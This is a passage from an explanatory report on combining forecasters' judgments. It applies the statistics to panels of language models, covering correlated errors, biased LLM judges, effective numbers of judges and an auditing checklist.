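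Extremizing can even push in the wrong direction. Suppose an event happens 10 percent of the time, and two forecasters with separate evidence both put its chance at 20 percent. Each forecaster's evidence raised the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Using both pieces of evidence gives odds of 1/9 × 2.25² = 0.56, or 36 percent. Extremizing by squaring the odds of 1/4 gives 6 percent. The model of Satopää and colleagues starts from even odds, as does any formula that pushes away from one half. If the base rate isn't one half, one has to push away from the base rate instead.

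The formula also overshoots when members are overconfident, because their forecasts are already too extreme. For these reasons, it is better to choose the power that would have given the pool the lowest log loss on past questions. Only one number needs estimating, so a modest record is enough to rule out the worst choices. A value below 1 means that the average itself was too confident. The power will be out of date if the members' sources change, for instance if forecasters who used to work apart start to read each other's reports.

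### Asking members what the others will say

A builder who doesn't know what information the members share can ask them. The same difficulty arises when members forecast quantities. *Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) analyses forecasters who share one public signal and each have one private signal. Suppose that all the signals have independent errors with a variance of 1, and that each of ten forecasters sensibly averages their two signals. The mean of the ten forecasts then gives half its weight to the public signal, though it is only one of eleven signals. The mean's error variance is 0.275, compared with 0.091 for an equal-weight average of all eleven signals.

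If the public signal is available on its own, the combination 1.82 × mean − 0.82 × public signal corrects the mean exactly, reducing the public signal's weight from one half to one eleventh. Wallis also reports Christopher Crowe's finding that published averages of economists' growth forecasts in 38 countries relied too heavily on earlier public forecasts. A correction would have cut the typical error for 2007 and 2008 by about 5 percent.

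Usually nobody can observe the public signal separately. In 2019, Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed a way round this called *pivoting*. Each member gives an estimate and also predicts the average estimate of the others. Suppose the truth is 100, the public signal is 120 and the private signals average 100. Members average their two signals, so their estimates average 110. Each member knows that the others also saw the 120, and uses their own estimate as the best guess of the others' private signals. The predictions therefore average (120 + 110)/2 = 115.

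The predictions depend more on the shared signal than the estimates do, so the gap between their averages shows which way to correct. The simplest version of the method moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the size of the gap, from 110 to 105. A step twice as long would reach 100 in this example, but the right length depends on how much members rely on their private signals, which the builder doesn't know. If members assume that everyone else thinks as they do, the two averages are the same and the method changes nothing.

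Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a version for votes in 2017. It chooses the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. The researchers asked people questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and what share of others would say yes. Most people wrongly say yes because Philadelphia is the famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong.

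Suppose 65 percent of people say yes and predict that 90 percent will say yes, while the 35 percent who say no predict that 70 percent will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 83 percent, but the actual share is 65 percent, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and it is the right answer.

To see why the rule works, suppose everyone knows that 65 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 percent if it were. Anyone who is not certain will predict a figure between 65 and 90. Philadelphia is not the capital, so the real share is 65 percent, which is lower than predicted. Across questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made about a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

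The assumption is strong, since people have to know how others would vote in each case. The rule also needs a minority who are right and understand why the others are wrong. If a question misleads everyone, no one predicts the mistake, so the method can't correct it.

### Two witnesses who agree

Choosing weights or powers requires judging how strongly agreement between predictors should count as evidence. Suppose two witnesses say that a car was blue. The car was either blue or green, and each witness is right 80 percent of the time for either color. The strength of their evidence is the probability that both would say "blue" if the car was blue, divided by the probability that both would say "blue" if it was green.

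If the witnesses are independent, this ratio is (0.8 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.2) = 16. If the second witness merely repeats the first, it is 0.8/0.2 = 4, the same as for one witness. If there is an even chance that the second copied, the ratio is

(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 0.72/0.12 = 6

which is much closer to 4 than to 16. If blue and green were equally likely at the start, the probability that the car was blue is 94 percent with independent witnesses, 80 percent with a copier and 86 percent when copying is an even bet.

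| Probability that the second witness copied | 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ratio | 16 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 6 | 4 |

The first small increases in the chance of copying weaken the evidence from agreement the most. Independent witnesses agree on a falsehood only 4 times in 100, so even a 10 percent chance of copying raises the rate of false agreement by 40 percent, while raising the rate of true agreement by only 2.5 percent.

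Adding more witnesses doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each witness is right 80 percent of the time, and there is an even chance that all of them are repeating one person. Otherwise they are independent. Three unanimous witnesses then give a likelihood ratio of 6.3, five give 5.6 and ten give 4.5. Ten independent witnesses would all be right only about 11 percent of the time, so complete agreement among ten suggests that they are repeating one person, and the ratio falls towards the 4 that a single witness gives.

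### Do dependent believers add weight?

Philosophers have debated the same point when asking whether it matters how many equally able people hold a view opposed to yours. Thomas Kelly argued in 2010 that numbers mean little without independence. If many people took a belief from one another or from one source, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the agreement of a few.

Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that this is too sweeping. People who rely on a source can still judge it for themselves. They may check whether it is trustworthy, notice if it says something absurd, and reject the claim if they have reason to. Their belief then depends on both the source and their own scrutiny, and Lackey held that such a believer can add weight.

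The witness example supports Lackey on this. Suppose the second person didn't see the car but questions the first witness and accepts the story only if it holds up. If the second person accepts 90 percent of true stories and 30 percent of false ones, the ratio for the two together is 4 × 0.9/0.3 = 12, three times the first witness's ratio alone, even though the second person's belief depends entirely on the first witness. A second person who accepts every story adds nothing, as Kelly's view implies.

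Zach Barnett's *Belief dependence* (2019) offers a test that covers both cases, which is whether one should have expected the thinkers to reach the same conclusion. If their agreement was certain in advance, the shared belief of twenty people is no stronger evidence than one person's. The test doesn't require knowing who influenced whom. Two economists who have never met but use the same model and data add no more evidence than one economist does. The careful questioner adds some because the story might have failed under questioning.

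A second person's agreement adds evidence only to the extent that they would have been more likely to disagree if the claim were false. If they accept nine stories in ten at random, their agreement is uncertain in advance, but the ratio stays at 4 because it is multiplied by 0.9/0.9, which is 1.

If a pool has answered questions whose answers are now known, the share of its unanimous answers that were right shows how much confidence to place in its unanimity on similar questions. If all the members agreed on 300 past questions and were right on 270, that confidence should be about 90 percent, give or take three or four points, even if a calculation that assumes independence gives 99.9 percent.

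## Testing a panel of language models

Developers often put the same question to several language models and count the answers, for instance to grade another model's work. Researchers can test such a panel more thoroughly than a jury or a group of economists, because every model can attempt thousands of questions with known answers.

### Resampling one model and mixing several

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. A developer can build a panel by asking one model many times or several models once each. Suppose a model answers three kinds of yes-or-no question.

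| The model | Share of questions | One answer right | Majority of very many answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nearly always knows the answer | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| wavers but leans the right way | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| leans the wrong way | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| All questions | 100% | 65.5% | 70% |

Taking the majority of a model's repeated answers corrects its occasional errors, but it also makes the result consistently wrong on questions the model usually gets wrong. However many answers the developer collects, the majority can't be right on more than 70 percent of questions. Only other models can correct the rest, provided they don't tend to give the same wrong answers.

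Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often such settled mistakes occur. Ding collected 265,000 answers from 53 students on a graduate computing course, who put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or one of its smaller versions 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On 28 percent of the science questions, GPT-4.1 made such a mistake for every student who asked, with at least 80 percent of its answers agreeing and at most 30 percent right. The students wrote their own prompts, so rewording these questions didn't help.

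Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 science questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent and GPT-4.1's from 46 to 39 percent. These figures are rough because there were so few questions, but GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content under every ordering on only 35 percent of the questions. When resampling a model, it is better to shuffle the options between samples, because otherwise any preference the model has for a position will push every sample toward the same answer.

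### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Mixing models helps only if their consistent mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using their answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

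This rate differs from the error correlation, which depends on how often two models fail on the same questions, regardless of which wrong answers they give. The rate matters when a question has more than two options. Suppose two of five members answer a four-option question correctly. If the other three each choose a different wrong option, the right answer wins with two votes. If all three choose the same wrong option, the right answer loses. That would happen one time in nine if they chose among the wrong options at random.

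The table gives the average rates and the results of a regression that estimates how much each feature of a pair changes the rate when the other features stay the same.

| Agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from random choice | 13% | 33% |
| Average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Effect of coming from the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of having the same basic architecture | +7.6 points | – |
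| Effect of both being one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On Helm, the accuracy of two models mattered far more to how often they shared wrong answers than whether they came from the same company. A builder who picks the strongest model from each of several companies can therefore still expect them to share many wrong answers. Models from different companies may also have undisclosed connections. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

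Some apparent shared mistakes are due to errors in the test. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same option that was marked wrong, and in six of the seven the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional, but they are concentrated among the questions on which models agree most.

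Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined both kinds of overlap in one measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, computed from the probability each gives to every option. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

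Suppose two models are right on 80 and 70 percent of four-option questions, both right on 65 percent and both wrong on 15 percent. For simplicity, assume that each model puts all its probability on one option. Chance agreement is then 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58. If the models choose the same wrong option on 10 percent of all questions, observed agreement is 0.75 and the similarity is 0.17/0.42, or 0.40. If their wrong options always differ, the similarity is 0.17. Kappa, which depends only on whether each answer is right, is 0.47 in both cases.

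Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this, and the cause is still unknown. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Both teams used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their results are not fully independent, but Kim and colleagues also found the pattern on Helm.

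### Judges that share mistakes with the models they grade

Developers often use a strong model as a *judge* to grade other models' answers when nobody has written an answer key. Suppose a judge is right on 80 percent of four-option questions and marks a model's answer correct if it matches the judge's own. It grades two models, and when the judge and a model are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, as on Helm.

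| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Judge and model both right | 58% | 78% |
| Both wrong | 18% | 8% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 68.8% | 82.8% |

The judge gives the weaker model credit for mistakes the judge also makes, and penalises the stronger model for being right where the judge is wrong. This shrinks a true gap of 30 points between the models to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern for the judges they tested on Helm, and some judges especially overrated models from their own company.

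Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade written answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers right and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

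Using another kind of judge may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and *decision models*, another type of automated judge, made correlated errors, and that moving to each company's more capable version did not remove the correlation. The paper suggests possible causes, including overly literal reading, shared training data and disagreement among the human raters, but could not separate them.

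### What nine judges are worth

Adding more judges should cancel out individual quirks, and Guneet Kohli tested how far it does in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

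The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective number of judges was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Kohli repeated the analysis on another set of sentence pairs (SNLI), on choices between two explanations (AlphaNLI) and on choices between two answers to a user's request (RewardBench).

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
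| Majority vote of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted vote of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The effective-number formula can mislead when applied to votes, but a direct comparison supports it here. The judges were right on an average of 67.5 percent of the MNLI items. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 75 percent of the time, which is better than the nine real judges did.

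All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9 percent. If they had erred independently, a unanimous answer would have been wrong only about once in 5,000 cases. Unanimous votes were still more reliable than split votes, which were right only 63 percent of the time.

Changing the prompt or the randomness barely changed the effective number, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. More sophisticated vote counting didn't help much either. On MNLI, Dawid and Skene's method lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7 percent, while weighting judges by their accuracy on other items raised it to 72.2 percent.

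The choice of items could account for some of the gap between the models and independent judges. Kohli chose equal numbers of items on which people disagreed a little, a moderate amount and a lot, and at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth only 5.8 independent ones on these items. That estimate draws each person's answer to an item separately, so the loss comes entirely from differences between items. The models lost much more, and even on the 179 clearest items the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones.

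The answer key also uses the label most people chose, so a judge can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer. If 55 people call a pair of sentences neutral and 45 call it a contradiction, a judge that answers "contradiction" is wrong by the key. The judges gave that answer too readily. It made up about half of the wrong answers on items that all nine missed, although people gave that label to only 16.5 percent of items. The models may count more pairs as contradictions than most people do. That is an error if the panel is meant to reproduce people's judgments, but it isn't evidence that the models share false beliefs. The RewardBench answers don't depend on a poll, however, and the judges' errors there had an even higher correlation of 0.44.

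The 94 percent figure is also an unrealistic target. Kohli calculated it by dividing the items into three levels of difficulty and assuming that judges err independently within each level. But items within a level still vary in difficulty, and the earlier formula for separately written programs shows that this alone makes judges fail together. With ten levels instead of three, differences in difficulty explained 13.5 percent of the shortfall on MNLI and up to about a third on another test.

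Finally, Kohli identified the best judge using the same items that measured its accuracy. On MNLI it was Qwen3-32B, which beat the next judge by 1.7 points, a gap that chance could easily produce. On SNLI it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user who picked the best judge on one test might not have had the best judge for the other, and using the panel avoids that choice. But choosing the best judge after seeing the results can't explain most of the 6.5-point gap on SNLI.

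On MNLI the panel beat its average judge by 4.5 points, which helps to reconcile these results with earlier enthusiasm for panels. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing a single large judge with a panel of smaller, more varied models, and reported that panels did better on six data sets. Kohli points out that they compared the panel with the average judge.

### Larger votes and families of models

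The results from two larger panels also depend on the benchmark. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 models that answer questions about images and weighted each vote by the model's accuracy. The image figures in the table come from VQAv2, the largest of three tests.

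| | Colombian law | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Average member | 74.6% | 78.7% |
| Vote | 84.3% | 86.7% |
| Best member | 90.5% | 86.3% |
| Oracle | 98.4% | 95.1% |

On Colombian law, the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models but scored six points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, which is true for someone who knows that Gemini is the best model. A modest set of labelled questions would probably have shown this, since Gemini's lead over every other model was statistically significant. But the vote scored almost ten points higher than a model chosen at random would have on average. The vote also included two models that were right less than 60 percent of the time, and the researchers did not report how a vote of the strongest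 few would have done.

The gap between 84.3 and 98.4 percent also overstates the possible gain, because an oracle gets credit for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. Only five questions were missed by every model, and Manrique and colleagues found ordinary reasons for these failures. In two, the right option was "both" or "none". Another required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine.

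The researchers also grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, and found that the strongest models clustered regardless of which company made them. Accurate models agree mostly because they are right, so this clustering isn't evidence of shared errors.

Bugaud measured error correlations among the 17 models, which came from eight *families*, or groups that share a design and much of their training. The average correlation was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. Five of the models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family. At a correlation of 0.67, five models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, but the Qwen2.5 models cast five votes. On 2.5 percent of the VQAv2 questions, the best model was right and the vote was wrong.

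An obvious remedy is to combine each family's answers into one and then take a vote across families. The next table shows how this changed accuracy on different groups of questions.

| Questions | Share | Change in accuracy | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models right | 41.6% | +0.1 points | +0.04 |
| Best model and majority right | 47.7% | −1.5 points | −0.72 |
| Best model right, majority wrong | 2.5% | +26.0 points | +0.65 |
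| Best model wrong, some other model right | 7.1% | −1.1 points | −0.08 |
| No model right | 1.1% | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the remedy lost about a tenth of a point, although Bugaud emphasises the 26 points. It corrected some cases where a large family had outvoted the best model, but it also gave weak families more influence on the many questions the vote had been getting right. A version that gave stronger families more weight gained 0.5 points on VQAv2 and lost 0.6 on a test of reading text in images, where the large Qwen2.5 family was also among the best.

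A milder rule gained 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three tests. It reduces each model's weight according to the size of its family and increases it if the family has a strong member. A program trained on labelled questions to choose among the models' answers gained 0.6 to 2.5 points. Correcting for families is therefore worthwhile if it takes no extra work, but most of the shared error remains because the correlation between families is still high.

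### Crowds of models that forecast

In forecasting, averaging can produce a probability that none of the members gave, so the ceiling Chen derived from the all-wrong rate doesn't apply. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) describes an encouraging 2024 study by Schoenegger and colleagues, in which the median forecast of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. But the study had only 31 questions, too few to detect a moderate difference.

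Douven collected forecasts from 15 models on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. The models had no access to search. Douven scored the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The main comparison used 94 questions settled after every model's training data ended.

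| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 |
| Plain mean | 0.313 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Always forecasting 50% | 0.250 |
| Formula using two models | 0.243 |
| Weights from a logistic regression | 0.241 |

Much of the improvement from learned weights, which Douven takes as a sign of crowd wisdom, probably came from making overconfident forecasts more cautious. Always answering 50 percent would have beaten the plain mean and nearly matched the best method, and the formula with two models can only produce probabilities between 27 and 73 percent. The logistic regression's forecasts did contain some real information. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, they gave the first a higher probability 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the plain mean.

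The learned weights tended to be larger for models whose errors correlated less with the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48) and were almost unrelated to the models' accuracy. That fits the theory of combining forecasts, but with only 15 models the evidence is borderline. Nine weights were negative, and Douven estimated the weights from only 160 questions, some of which might have appeared with their answers in the models' training data.

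That contamination affects any test on past events. Models whose training cutoff came after some of the questions were settled were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on those questions than on later ones. On the original set of questions, the small models' Brier score was 36 percent higher (worse) than that of the large commercial models, but on the 94 clean questions it was only 9 percent higher.

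People did far better than the models on the original 208 questions, where the models' mean had a Brier score of 0.266 and the market's final prices scored 0.098. Final prices reflect later news, but even prices from August 2025, when the most recent training data ended, had about half the models' error. However, Aitchison and colleagues describe the leading language-model systems, which gather news before forecasting, as approaching the accuracy of skilled human forecasters.

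Studies differ on whether a crowd of models beats its best member. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two weaker models together can match a stronger one that isn't in the pool. They used 70 forecasters from ForecastBench, a public collection of model forecasts, in 16 groups whose members had answered more than 1,000 of the same questions. In 11 groups, at least one pair of weaker models, with weights learned from earlier data, matched or beat the strongest model. In all 16, at least one pair came within 5 percent of the strongest model's Brier score. Each group had about 70 weaker pairs on average, so finding one good pair is less impressive than picking it in advance would be. Adding more models did not consistently help.

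*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports the opposite result from a tournament in which models and people judged new ventures before the outcomes were known. Every combination that the researchers tried, including all 20 models together and the best human expert paired with the best model, did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The members differed greatly in skill, whereas the five models in Aitchison and colleagues' tests had nearly equal scores, and mixing them helped. Both results fit the earlier condition for adding a less accurate member, which allows only a small gap in accuracy when errors overlap heavily.

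### Checks without an answer key

The tests so far all require known answers, but people often use panels because they don't have any. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, devised a check that doesn't need them. They ask two models separately about a pair of claims of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one, whichever it is.

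Suppose the two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, so the check detects a joint contradiction. It misses the other 4 because at least one model rejects the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues call the detectable rate, here 6 percent, the *consistency floor*, because the true rate of shared error can't be lower. They prove that unlabelled answers alone can't justify a higher floor. Without labels, a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its opposite looks the same as one that is right.

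They tested 15 openly available models. On three of the data sets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes. The provable floor on this rate was only 2 to 11 percent. A high floor therefore proves that there is a problem, but a low one is little reassurance, especially for models that rarely contradict themselves.

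Gorbett and colleagues also examined the common advice to pair models from different families. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing across families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

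The double-fault formula explains why. If two members each accept 20 percent of false claims, both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time even if their errors were independent. The table shows how the double-fault rate changes.

| Each member's error rate | Error correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Reducing the error rate by a quarter helps about twice as much as reducing the correlation by more than a quarter. In the study, part of the smaller benefit disappeared because two families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average and appeared only in the mixed pairs. Without them, mixing families lowered shared error by one point with one type of probe and not at all with the other. A builder should therefore not accept a noticeably weaker model just because another company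 made it.

Agreement is another signal that needs no labels, and Ding measured when it is reliable. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, models answered correctly more often on questions where their 50 answers agreed more, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation was higher on the mathematics questions, where wrong answers can be spread over a thousand numbers, than on the four-option science questions.

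Agreement was the weakest signal of correctness for GPT-4.1, the largest model in the main study. On 77 percent of the science questions, at least 80 percent of its answers agreed, and its majority answer was wrong on 48 percent of those questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, the corresponding figures were 62 and 36 percent. When a model agrees with itself on nearly everything, agreement can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A smaller test of three of Anthropic's Claude models had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate, and its agreement was a better guide to whether its answers were right.

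Agreement between models from different companies was not a reliable sign of a correct answer either. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a science question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases. Their general preferences among options alone would have produced about 5 matches.

Agreement is more useful for deciding how many answers to collect. In a simulation, Ding stopped sampling once a clear consensus had formed, which used 60 percent fewer answers than always collecting 50. The majority's error rate did not change, because further samples rarely change a model's settled answer, whether right or wrong.

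### Auditing a panel

The earlier steps for measuring a pool also apply to a panel. The audit below adds checks that matter for language models and needs at least a few hundred labelled cases.

1. Record the exact version of each model, the prompts and the date. Ding could not recover the versions behind the students' runs. Repeat the audit whenever a member changes.

2. For forecasts and recent facts, use only cases settled after every member's training data ended. Shuffle the order of any options. If the real task has no options to choose from, test without them.

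3. Ask each model every question several times. Errors that vary between samples will shrink with more sampling. Errors that recur in nearly every sample need a different model, better evidence or a person.

4. When checking for faulty questions, look first at those on which the members chose the same wrong answer. Note where a missing document or a shared reading of the instructions explains the failure, since a better prompt may fix it.

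5. Choose the best single model on one half of the cases, and compare it with the panel on the other half. Include the best model sampled as many times as the panel has members, because that costs about as much. The standard error of the difference is about √(d/n), where d is the share of cases on which only one of the two is right and n is the number of cases. If d is 10 percent, 1,000 cases give a standard error of 1 percentage point, so a gap of less than 2 points could be chance.

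6. Measure the error correlations within and between families. Then compare the ordinary vote with one that gives large families less weight.

7. Besides the accuracy of unanimous answers, record how often the panel is right when it is split, and send split cases to a person if an error would be costly. Also have a person check a random sample of unanimous answers, because shared errors are invisible there.

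8. Where there are no labels, write pairs of opposite claims and count how often members accept both. To choose between equally accurate candidates, the text comparison of Tieman and Markou gives a weak hint about which of them share fewer mistakes.
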